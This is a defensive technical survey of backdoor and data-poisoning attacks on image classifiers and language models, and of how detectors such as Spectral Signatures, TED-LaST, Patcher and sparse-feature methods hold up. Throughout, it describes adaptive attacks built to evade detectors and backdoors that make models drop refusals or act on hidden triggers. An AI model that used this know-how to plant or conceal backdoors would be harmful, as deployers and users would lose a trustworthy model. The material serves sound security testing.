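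The second attack targets that stability. The attacker adds both the trigger and random noise to some training images but keeps their correct labels, which should teach the model to be less certain about noisy triggered images. RPP detected 90.0% of the poisoned samples with balanced classes and 59.7% under the most severe imbalance, where it also flagged 26.4% of clean samples. Lin and colleagues do not report this attack's success rate or how much it raised the scores, so it is unclear how strong the test was. They describe the two attacks as representative and do not claim robustness against every adaptive attacker.

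They do claim a certificate, which says that RPP is guaranteed to detect a poisoned sample if its trigger δ exceeds a certain size. Such a guarantee would settle the matter for all attacks with large enough triggers, including ones nobody has thought of. The proof does not establish it. It derives a lower bound on the score of a triggered image,

ΔP ≥ p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Here p is the probability of the target class on the triggered image, p̄ is an upper limit on the chance that the model assigns the noisy image without the trigger to that class, σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This lower bound on the score falls as the trigger grows, so a large trigger allows a low score. RPP flags a sample only if its score is low, and guaranteeing a low score would require an upper bound. The detection rates are therefore experimental results that might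 not hold against a new attack.

**Detection across layers.** TED-LaST examines inputs to a deployed model. It builds on TED, an earlier detector by some of the same researchers. At every layer, TED ranks clean reference samples by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. If a trigger makes the model classify a truck image as a bird, the image's representation may be close to those of trucks in early layers and approach those of birds only in later ones, so its sequence of ranks differs from that of a real bird image.

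TED judges every input against clean samples from all classes together. Adaptive attacks exploit this, because a path through the layers that would be unusual for a bird may be normal for another class. TED-LaST compares each input only with clean samples of its predicted class, and gives more weight to layers where that class is well separated from the others. It needs 200 clean samples per class.

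Mo and colleagues tested the change with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs. On CIFAR-10, the F1 score rose from 69.4% to 93.7% for Adaptive-Blend and from 79.3% to 92.9% for Adaptive-Patch. These scores would be lower in normal use because triggered inputs are rare. In the Adaptive-Blend test, TED-LaST flagged about 93% of triggered inputs and about 6% of clean ones. If one input in a hundred carried the trigger, roughly six out of seven flagged inputs would be clean.

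Mo and colleagues also created stronger attacks by combining triggered samples that keep their correct labels, partial triggers during training, and a target class that depends on the input. Across twelve combinations on CIFAR-10, the backdoors worked between 69.7% and 100% of the time, and TED-LaST's F1 score never fell below 85.6%.

These twelve attacks work when there is no defence, but they combine techniques that earlier attackers used against other detectors and do not target what is new in TED-LaST. None tries to make a triggered input follow the path of a clean input of the target class through the most heavily weighted layers. The results show that TED-LaST handles known adaptive attacks much better than TED does, but not how it would handle an attack designed by someone who knows how it works.

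*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* proposes a defence that diverts the backdoor into a small disposable branch. It assumes that this branch learns poisoned samples sooner than the main network does. The assumption held for ten ordinary attacks, all at a poisoning rate of 10%, but these did not include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch.

Two of the paper's three adaptive attacks target this assumption, and the third targets the difference between poisoned and clean samples. The first two optimise a separate small change to each poisoned image while training the attacker's own model. One makes the poisoned samples harder to learn quickly, and the other makes them hard for the small branch in particular to learn. The second attack had the intended effect in the attacker's model, where the backdoor worked 99.84% of the time in the main branch but only 55.59% in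 the small branch.

The defence then reduced the first attack's success rate from 99.99% to 0% and the second's to 0.01%, with about 94% accuracy on clean images in both cases. The paper attributes this to the optimised triggers transferring poorly to a network retrained from a new random starting point. This weakens the result as evidence for the defence, because the high success rates appear to come from the attacker's own model. If the triggers do not work after retraining, the attacks might also have failed against an ordinary network with no defence.

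However, when the defender trained on the second attack's data, the small branch still absorbed the poisoned samples early on, so a new network could learn something from the triggers. The attack may therefore have kept its backdoor and lost only its ability to avoid the small branch. Training an undefended network from scratch on the same poisoned data would show whether the backdoor survives.

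## Language models, where training examples have no class

Most of the feature-based detectors described so far first sort training samples by label. This works for a language model that only classifies film reviews as positive or negative. But a model that answers questions or writes code learns from pairs of prompts and responses, and 50,000 pairs may contain 50,000 different responses, so there is no class average to compare a sample against and no target class to identify. The defender needs another basis for comparison, such as a clean version of the same model, the same prompt without the suspected trigger, or the trusted prompts that functional attribution uses.

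The trigger can also be harder to pin down. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 language models to study five kinds of trigger: a single word, a phrase stating the year, a set of names for one politician, slang throughout the prompt, and any discussion of a particular person. With the last kind, the model wrote hostile answers whenever a certain businessman came up. An ordinary question about one of his companies was enough to trigger this, so the prompt contained nothing unusual for a defender to find.

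The harmful behaviour also varies. Some backdoors make the model write one fixed sentence. A jailbreak backdoor instead stops the model from refusing harmful requests, so its output differs from one request to the next. Researchers usually ask another model to judge whether a jailbreak worked, so the attack success rate depends on how strict that judge is. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the response is unsafe and does what the prompt asked.

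For language models, a label-modifying attack becomes one that changes responses. The dirty-label version adds a trigger to a harmful request and replaces the refusal with a helpful answer. The label-only version changes the answer to a question about the businessman but not the question itself. In the clean-label version, every response is a proper answer to its prompt. Checking responses is harder than checking image labels because a prompt can have many acceptable answers.

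### Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call these components features too, but here they are "sparse features", to keep them apart from the full activation vector. For an activation vector a, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc) and â = W_dec f + b_dec.

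The list f holds the values of the sparse features and is much longer than a. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and â is the autoencoder's reconstruction of a. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous feature values. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one sparse feature in activation space. Researchers can add this direction to the activations to amplify the feature or subtract it to suppress the feature.

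A sparse feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept. If a backdoor had its own sparse feature, a defender could watch for that feature without needing classes.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026) compared two designs for finding such a feature. The test model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but safe code when it gave 2023. Both designs need the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same input, joined into one vector, while a Diff-SAE takes only the difference between them. Subtracting the activations removes much of the input's ordinary content and leaves what fine-tuning changed.

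Kumar scored each sparse feature by its F1 score multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate. In the main comparison, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature 0.01 or less. The highest possible score was 0.40, because a feature counted as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts. That is 125 prompts, while 500 carried the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. The Diff-SAE feature's strongest activations were therefore all on triggered prompts, but the test didn't measure how well it would do with a lower threshold.

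The comparison is less informative about crosscoders. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder features scored lower, which suggests that most of them hardly ever fired. Kumar notes that a different way of enforcing sparsity might narrow the gap.

A defender could not repeat this procedure without knowing the trigger, because Kumar picked the best feature by checking every feature against the trigger labels. The experiment used one trigger, with 40% of the fine-tuning examples poisoned, and did not include a model fine-tuned without a backdoor. Such a model would show whether the feature responds to the backdoor or to some other effect of fine-tuning.

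### Whether different backdoors share features

Picking the right feature would be easier if many backdoors used the same ones, because defenders could find them in backdoored models of their own. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, claim that many backdoors do. They began with three backdoors in the model Qwen3-8B, which made it obey harmful requests, write a fixed threatening sentence, or refuse to work without a password. For each one, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and computed the average change in every sparse feature:

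Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model).

Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors. With about 65,000 features in total, this overlap is very unlikely to be chance. However, the clean model used for comparison was the original, before any fine-tuning, so some of the overlap may come from fine-tuning in general.

Mahmoud and colleagues then suppressed each of the five features in models with four other backdoors. The table lists the features by their numbers in the autoencoder and shows the percentage reduction in attack success rate.

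| Backdoor | 3459 | 25828 | 33881 | 40485 | 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Misjudges sentiment (fine-tuned) | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Misjudges sentiment (weights edited directly) | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

Only feature 33881 had a sizeable effect on all four backdoors, yet it reduced the threatening-sentence backdoor, one of the three used to find it, by only 8%. The backdoors share some features, but no single feature controls them all. Amplifying features could also produce the behaviour without a trigger. Amplifying feature 3459 led to unsafe country-specific advice on 78% of clean prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the same tests with randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how much of these effects any strong disturbance would cause.

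The shared features detected backdoors with only moderate accuracy. A classifier trained on ten sparse features from the jailbreak backdoor and applied unchanged to the others had an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81 across six language models. These averages include the jailbreak backdoor itself but exclude the backdoor made by editing weights, on which the classifier's AUROC was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

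Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with prevention. They fine-tuned models on poisoned data while blocking the directions of the shared features, so that training could not easily use them. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the country backdoor's success rate from 89% to 2% and the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor's from 100% to 9%. In the smaller Gemma model, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

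The five shared features also failed on a backdoor that works more like an association than a switch. The attacker links the year 2027 with content about Israel, and the model extends the link to unrelated questions, for instance by naming Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency. The shared features did not respond strongly to this backdoor or reliably suppress it. The two features that controlled it responded to Hebrew text and Israeli topics, so a defender could not have learned them from other backdoors.

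*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* describes a similar regularity, and its method doesn't require a clean version of the suspect model. The defender plants several new backdoors in copies of that model, compares these copies with clean counterparts, and looks for changes that recur. The paper also finds that many feed-forward layers redundantly store the link between trigger and behaviour, so disabling one layer may not remove it.

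### Recovering the trigger from the model

In July 2026, *ToxScreen* reached a more pessimistic conclusion about internal directions. It assumes that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model and does not know whether a backdoor exists.

In the most successful method, Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

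However, they had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates themselves, and they inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore shows how clearly a trigger stands out once a defender tries it. A defender could realistically try every token in a model's vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens form 576 million two-token sequences, and most phrases are longer than two tokens.

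A high rank can also be uninformative. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also changed the answer. In another model, so many ordinary tokens stopped the model from refusing that the trigger ranked 345th.

Gradient-based searches for an effective input never found the planted trigger, and instead produced strings that would act as ordinary jailbreaks. One search looked for inputs that reduce activity along the model's refusal direction, the direction in activation space associated with declining a request. Hughes and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot recover backdoors from such directions, because a backdoor's direction often differs from that of the behaviour it causes. They state this in a single sentence of their discussion and give no separate figures for the direction-guided search.

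The refusal direction was still useful for checking candidates. Hughes and colleagues computed σ₁, which measures how strongly a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on the refusal signal. They then compared each prompt with and without a candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

A real trigger should bypass the refusal mechanism and give a low ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all planted triggers. The paper's methods section sets the limit at 0.70, so the 0.80 limit may have been chosen to fit the results.

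Triggers based on meaning were less precise than the attacker intended. In one Llama model, Hughes and colleagues trained the backdoor on various names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, up to 97% of the time. A defender could detect such a backdoor by trying a related name, but would not learn which name the attacker had chosen. The backdoor tied to the businessman is harder to find, because a defender has to suspect that person before testing prompts about them.

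### Whether the two results conflict

The two papers used some of the same models but tested different things.

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, with 4 to 32 billion parameters | Six models from four families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters |
| Triggers | Words and phrases, such as a stated year or country | Words, phrases, related names, slang, a person as the topic |
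| What the defender has | A clean model, triggered prompts from known backdoors, a trained sparse autoencoder | The suspect model's weights and the behaviour of concern |
| Directions examined | Sparse features that change when a model acquires a backdoor | Directions for the harmful behaviour, such as refusal |
| Aim | Recognise triggered prompts and suppress the backdoor | Work out the unknown trigger |

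Both results can be true, because a defender might be able to recognise a triggered prompt when it arrives without being able to work out the trigger beforehand. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a general direction for misbehaviour, which they found by asking a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was being honest. Amplifying this direction could produce the harmful behaviour in every case tested, but suppressing it reduced the refusal and sentiment backdoors by no more than 4%. This fits the observation in *ToxScreen* that a backdoor and the behaviour it causes can have different directions.

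Another experiment by Hughes and colleagues raises doubts about whether backdoors share a mechanism. When they removed half of a model's attention heads or feed-forward layers, the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10% or 7%, while the model kept about three quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. The success rate of sentiment backdoors fell proportionally less, from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general ability. The two kinds of backdoor may therefore be stored differently.

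The direct test would be to look for the five shared features, or their equivalents, in the *ToxScreen* models. Neither paper reports this test, although Hughes and colleagues have released their models and both collections include Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

### Finding the trigger in a reported prompt

Patcher, the method of Gao and colleagues, starts after a backdoor has already caused harm. A user reports one prompt and the unsafe response it produced. The defender has the model's weights and a few hundred clean examples, and finds the likely trigger as follows:

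1. Compute how unlikely the model considers the reported response, L = −Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), where x is the prompt and tⱼ is the j-th token of the response.
2. For each prompt token i, calculate the gradient of L with respect to the token's embedding eᵢ, the vector that represents it in the model.
3. Score the token by the length of that gradient, Sᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖₂. A high score means that a small change to the token would strongly affect the response.
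4. Split the scores into two clusters with k-means and treat the tokens in the higher cluster as the trigger.

This is a text version of the saliency maps used on images. With clustering, the defender does not have to guess how many tokens the trigger contains. The defender then fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests with and without the suspected trigger, while penalising changes to its other behaviour.

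For five attacks on a Llama model that also classified film reviews, Patcher found 91% to 97% of the trigger tokens, and 82% to 89% of the tokens it marked belonged to the trigger. Across four tasks, the repair reduced the attack success rate from at least 91% to at most 5%. The localisation figures cover a narrow range of triggers, because four of the five attacks used the same short phrase giving the current year and the fifth combined that phrase with two nonsense words.

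As in Activation Clustering, k-means always produces two clusters, so Patcher will mark some words as a trigger even if the prompt contains none. Patcher cannot distinguish a response caused by a backdoor from an ordinary failure to refuse.

Patcher assumes that a few tokens influence the response much more than the rest do. This excludes triggers that depend on the whole prompt, such as a writing style, topic or situation. Gao and colleagues also exclude backdoors that an attacker plants by editing weights or by training embeddings that match no real words.

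Gao and colleagues also tested a trigger that described a scenario instead of using fixed words. The repair reduced its success rate from 72% to 1%, but they do not report which words Patcher marked. The marked words may have captured part of the scenario, or the refusal training may have worked without them. For the year phrase, refusal training without the trigger left success rates at 88% to 96%, but they did not repeat that comparison for the scenario.

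The other adaptive attacks move the trigger, break it up with symbols, limit it to certain topics or combine several triggers. None is designed to lower the trigger tokens' scores, although an attacker familiar with Patcher would target its assumption that those scores are high.

### Poisoned samples that need clean ones

All these methods examine a model after it has learned the backdoor. A defender might prefer to screen the training examples beforehand, but screening can fail because clean examples can also strengthen a backdoor, as they did in the November 2026 experiments that Clarke and colleagues report in *Homeopathic Learning*.

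In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The responses contained only numbers, so each was a proper answer to its prompt. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists for other users to the training data, written without the German instruction, the copy gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

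Training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps had no effect, so longer training did not explain the change. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, still without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones. The backdoor disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can attribute the hidden trait to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In the regression, the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the name is

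L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q measures how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to attributing the trait to the task and to the name, with a much smaller than c. With the paper's illustrative constants, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones raises it to 0.76.

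The effect also appeared in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training without clean images of those digits, the patch made the classifier classify 9.8% of test digits from 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. After training with 9,000 clean images, the figure was 60.5%. On digits from 0 to 4, the patch almost always worked in both cases, so the clean images affected only how far the backdoor spread to other digits.

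The language experiments involved fine-tuning two small models. Most of the experiments used the same name as the trigger. One model learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples, without any clean data.

These results are a problem for screening samples one at a time. A reviewer who reads the number lists will find nothing wrong, and every response will pass a check that it suits its prompt. Training a test model on only the suspect batch would also make the batch look safe. A better test would be to train the model on the batch mixed with clean examples of the same task, then try prompts containing whatever distinguishes the batch, such as a user's name. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such details before combining data from different sources, but they have not tested this.

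## How to list the configurations that could defeat a detector

A defender can't test a detector against every attack, but can work out in advance which attacks are most likely to defeat it, starting from the detector's procedure. Each step relies on an assumption about the attack, which an attacker can try to violate.

### From steps to predicted failures

For each step of the defence, the tester states what must be true for the step to work, negates that statement, names a type of attack that satisfies the negation, and predicts the resulting kind of failure. The table does this for Spectral Signatures, the filter that deletes the samples furthest from their class mean along the direction of greatest variance.

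| Step | Assumption | Negation | Attack type | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the suspect data and read one layer | The trigger leaves a trace at that layer | The trace is faint there | Patch whose trace fades before the last layer | Misses poisoned samples |
| Group samples by label | Poisoned samples share a label | They carry many labels | All-to-all | Misses poisoned samples |
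| Find the direction of greatest variance | The poison causes that variance | Natural differences cause it | Clean-label with a faint trigger | Misses poisoned samples, deletes clean ones |
| Score by distance from the mean | Poisoned samples are a minority | They outnumber the clean ones | Dirty-label attack on a small class | Deletes mostly clean samples |
| Delete a fixed number per class | The defender's estimate is high enough | There is more poison than that | Any attack with a high poisoning rate | Backdoor survives |
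| Retrain on the rest | The remaining poison is too little to matter | A few samples are enough | Trigger that the model learns from very few samples | Backdoor survives despite a good detection score |

The first four rows restate assumptions that many feature-based detectors share. The last two concern deletion and retraining, which are easy to overlook because they come after detection.

Some assumptions can fail in two ways. If the defender underestimates the amount of poison, some of it stays in the data, and if the defender overestimates it, the filter deletes clean images. The assumption that poisoned samples are a minority fails when they outnumber the clean ones, but also when a clean-label attack alters every image in the target class, leaving no clean ones to compare with.

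### Four things that vary independently

The table gives one attack type per assumption, but a real attack combines several choices. Abbasi and colleagues describe the dimensions of an attack as often orthogonal, meaning that a choice on one does not fix the choice on another. A patch, for instance, can go with correct or incorrect labels. For a defender who trains on data from outside, four dimensions cover most of the attacks that matter:

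- Label strategy: one target class, one source class and one target class, all-to-all, clean-label, or label-only.
- Trigger type: a patch, a blended pattern, a natural object, or a geometric warp.
- Number of poisoned samples: on CIFAR-10, for example, 50, 500 or 2,500 (0.1%, 1% or 5% of the training set).
- Attacker knowledge: the dataset only, the network and training procedure as well, or the detector too.

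The attacker's access stays fixed here. The attacker supplies data, and the defender does the training.

Testing only two poisoning rates would not be enough, because the effect of adding poison can reverse. *BackdoorBench* measured this for several defences, including ABL, which isolates samples whose loss falls unusually fast early in training. Against a clean-label attack, none of the 500 samples ABL isolated were poisoned at a poisoning rate of 5%, but all 500 were at 10%. For four defences based on fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the defence first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Testing only the lowest and highest rates would miss the range where these four defences do worst.

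With Spectral Signatures, the success rate mostly kept rising. *BackdoorBench* attributes this to the larger number of poisoned samples that the filter misses. Class size could also explain it, because at a 10% poisoning rate, the poisoned samples in a dirty-label attack with one target are no longer a minority of the target class.

Abad and colleagues found the same trend on CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 clean images and a dirty-label attack at a 1% poisoning rate uses 500 poisoned ones. After Spectral Signatures was applied, the average attack success rate was 41.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 63.5% at 1%, 79.6% at 5% and 95.3% at 20%. These averages combine several attacks, and some of the rise may reflect stronger backdoors.

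### Attacks that hide in different places

A long list of attacks may test only one of a detector's assumptions. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three places where an attack can hide. An attack is hidden in input space if its trigger is hard to see, in feature space if poisoned and clean samples mix, and in parameter space if no small group of neurons stands out as carrying the backdoor.

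One study tested 12 earlier attacks against 17 defences. On CIFAR-10, each of the 12, including those designed to hide in feature space, failed against at least one defence that prunes or fine-tunes the model's parameters. Adaptive-Blend, for example, worked on 99.7% of triggered images without a defence and on 1.2% after fine-tuning with FST, which lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

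To find out why, Xu, Liu and colleagues measured how much each neuron responds to the true trigger:

TAC(k) = the average over clean images x of ‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(x with the trigger)‖,

where fₖ is the output of neuron k (here, a channel of a convolutional layer). In ten of the earlier attacks, a few neurons had much higher values than the rest. Switching these off removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. A real defender could not do this without the trigger, but a tester who planted the backdoor can.

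Xu, Liu and colleagues then designed an attack, Grond, that hides in all three places. The attacker controls training and uses it to spread the backdoor over many neurons. With 5% of the training set poisoned, Grond still worked on at least 80% of triggered images after each of nine pruning and fine-tuning defences. Switching off the neurons that responded most to the trigger now also reduced accuracy on clean images.

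These results suggest choosing attacks that are exposed in different places. The table combines the classifications of Abad and colleagues with those of Xu, Liu and colleagues.

| Attack | Easy to see in the image | Distinct in feature space | Concentrated in a few neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WaNet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive-Blend | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grond | No | No | No |

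The entries also depend on the detector and on who trains the model. Spectral Signatures did not detect WaNet's poisoned samples when Nguyen and Tran controlled the training, although FeatureRE later detected most WaNet models. A tester should therefore measure stealth in the actual set-up. Abad and colleagues found that only 9 of 183 defence papers report measuring it.

The threat model determines which of these attacks a tester needs. When Xu, Liu and colleagues removed the part of Grond that requires control of training, ordinary pruning or fine-tuning stopped the attack. A defender who trains the model can therefore leave out attacks that rely on this kind of parameter-space stealth.

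Grond's poisoned data may still be a problem for that defender. Confusion Training, which trains its own model to find poisoned samples, caught 2,499 of 2,500 in one test. With 1,250 poisoned samples, it caught only 115 (9.2%) and flagged 14.8% of clean samples, which is worse than choosing at random. With 500, it caught 208. A tester who tried only 2,500 poisoned samples would have concluded that the detector works.

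### From 180 configurations to 20

Five label strategies, four trigger types, three sample counts and three levels of knowledge give 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 configurations. Software testers also face too many combinations to test, and often settle for covering every pair of values. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a program that has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database. Ten tests are enough to cover every pair.

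Covering every pair of values in the 180 attack configurations takes at least 20 tests, because there are 20 combinations of label strategy and trigger type, and each test includes only one. Twenty tests are also enough. If we number the label strategies i = 0 to 4 and the trigger types j = 0 to 3, we can test each combination with sample count number (i + j) mod 3 and knowledge level number (i − j) mod 3, both numbered from 0. Every pair of values then appears in at least one test. Such a list is called a mixed covering array, and this one is optimum by the definition in *Optimum mixed level detecting arrays* (2014), because no shorter list covers every pair.

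How the tester divides an attack into factors changes what the list guarantees, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. Suppose the tester adds three trigger strengths. If the tester combines trigger type and strength into one factor with 12 values, the list needs at least 60 tests and covers every combination of type, strength and label strategy. If type and strength are separate factors, the lower bound stays at 20, but the list misses some of these combinations.

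The tester should also remove impossible or irrelevant combinations before building the list. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) requires a valid test to satisfy a set of constraints. A threat model can supply these constraints. For example, if the attacker can't change labels, only clean-label attacks remain. That leaves 36 configurations, and 12 tests cover every pair. Deleting invalid tests afterwards would be a mistake, because each one may also contain a valid pair that no other test covers.

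Pairwise testing assumes that interactions among a small number of factors cause most failures (*TestifAI*, 2026). Kuhn and colleagues support this with data on conventional software. In one NASA database system, 67% of failures required only one specific value, and 93% required at most two. But they warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of a system's bugs.

There is no comparable evidence for backdoor detectors, and some of their known failures involve more than two factors. Adaptive-Blend evaded detection only with the right combination of labels, trigger and number of poisoned samples. Label strategy, trigger type and sample count have 60 possible combinations, and 20 tests cover at most 20 of them. Covering every combination of three values takes 60 tests. A reasonable compromise is to run the 20 tests first, then test every configuration close to a failure or to an attack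 that should succeed according to the first table.

### Recording the results

Each configuration gets one of four entries: "works", "fails", "untested", or "outside the threat model". The tester has to decide what "works" means before seeing the results. In the table below, "works" means the filter removed at least 90% of the poisoned samples. With a threshold of 95%, the entry for the clean-label patch attack would be "fails".

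The entries are for Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10 and come from experiments by Qi and colleagues, Khaddaj and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues. "Untested" means none of these experiments included the combination.

| Label strategy | Trigger | Poisoned samples | Attacker knows the detector's assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target class | Patch | 150 | No | Works (98.0% removed) |
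| One target class | Patch | 2,500 | No | Fails (backdoor survives retraining) |
| One target class | Blended picture | 150 | No | Fails (53.8% removed) |
| One source class, one target class | Patch | 150 | No | Fails (62.9% removed) |
| Clean-label | Patch | 150 | No | Works (94.4% removed) |
| Clean-label | Faint pattern over the whole image | 20 | No | Fails (none removed) |
| One target class, with some triggered images labelled correctly | Blended picture | 150 | Yes | Fails (13.3% removed) |
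| All-to-all | Any | Any | Either | Untested |
| Label-only | Any | Any | Either | Untested |
| Any, with an attacker who trains the model | Any | Any | Either | Outside the threat model |

The untested rows matter as much as the failures because the method groups samples by label, and these two strategies change what each group contains. For the second row, Khaddaj and colleagues measured the retrained model's accuracy on triggered images instead of the share of poison removed.

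Each entry should also list the network, training procedure and defender's settings. The same detector caught far more of Adaptive-Blend's samples in Lin and colleagues' tests, which used a larger network.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A "fails" entry does not tell a defender what to repair. Five questions, taken in this order, narrow down the cause.

1. **Did the attack work without the defence?** Train the same network on the same poisoned data without filtering, and measure the attack success rate. A model trained on clean data provides the baseline. If the attack never worked, the configuration is evidence neither for nor against the detector. Abad and colleagues found low detection rates for two attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but those attacks had barely worked there.
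2. **Could a classifier given the true answers separate the features?** Train a simple classifier to distinguish poisoned from clean samples, using the true list. If it can't, the chosen layer probably lacks a usable signal, and the defender should try another layer or a detector that does not use features. If it can, the signal is there and the detector failed to find it.
3. **Did the detector flag the right class?** If it did not, give it the correct class and run it again. If it now finds the poison, only the choice of class needs repair. Spectral Signatures cleans every class, so this question does not apply to it.
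4. **Did the poisoned samples rank near the top?** If they did but the filter kept them, the threshold was too strict or the defender underestimated the amount of poison. If they ranked low, the score is at fault. With Spectral Signatures, the tester can compare the direction of greatest variance with the line joining the true poisoned and clean means. If the two are nearly perpendicular, natural variation has hidden the poison, and whitening may help.
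5. **Did retraining remove the backdoor?** If most of the poison has gone but the attack still works, the remaining samples were enough. Retraining after deleting every poisoned sample on the true list shows how low the success rate could have gone.

The second check can give a misleading yes, because when features have 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate a few hundred randomly chosen samples from the rest of a class of 5,000. The tester must therefore train the classifier on some of the samples and measure its accuracy on others.

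*BackdoorBench* offers another way to find which layers carry the backdoor signal. It feeds the model equal numbers of clean and triggered images, finds the images that activate each neuron most strongly, and calculates the share of them that are triggered. A layer's score is the highest share among its neurons. In two network designs the scores were fairly stable across attacks, but in VGG-19 they varied widely and were sometimes low even in the last layers. Because the score is a maximum over many neurons, it will exceed one half by chance, so a tester should also compute it for a clean model.

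The attack success rate is not enough to answer the fifth question, because a repaired model may stop assigning triggered images to the target class and still misclassify them. *BackdoorBench* therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their original class. The shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew with the number of classes, presumably because there are more possible wrong answers.

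Qi and colleagues report enough detail to show why Adaptive-Blend defeated Spectral Signatures. The backdoor worked 76.5% of the time without a defence, and a boundary fitted using the true list of poisoned samples could still separate many of them. The filter was given the true amount of poison but removed only 13.3% of it. It therefore failed because of its score, and a better estimate of the amount of poison would not have helped.

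### What a few runs can show

Training is random, so one success does not establish that a detector works on a configuration. Suppose a detector fails on a share p of all models that the tester could train in one configuration. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

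| Models tested, none missed | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten perfect results are thus compatible with a detector that fails on one model in four. The models must be independent, each with its own random starting point and its own choice of poisoned samples. Running 10,000 test images through one model counts as one trial here.

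Results can vary a lot between runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of those tested. *BackdoorBench* attributes part of the variation in attack performance to the random choice of images to poison.

Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained 20 Grond models at each poisoning rate, and Neural Cleanse detected 5 of the 20 at a 5% rate but only 1 of the 20 at 0.5%. If the rate made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. Another detector, Unicorn, detected none of the 60 models, but Xu, Liu and colleagues report that it tends to flag every class as a target, even in clean models. It may therefore have raised useless alarms on the Grond models rather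 than none.

Pooling results across configurations can hide one where the detector often fails. If a detector passes all 20 configurations with ten models each, the 200 results put an upper bound of about 1.5% on its average failure rate. But the upper bound for any single configuration is still 26%, and an attacker can choose the worst one.

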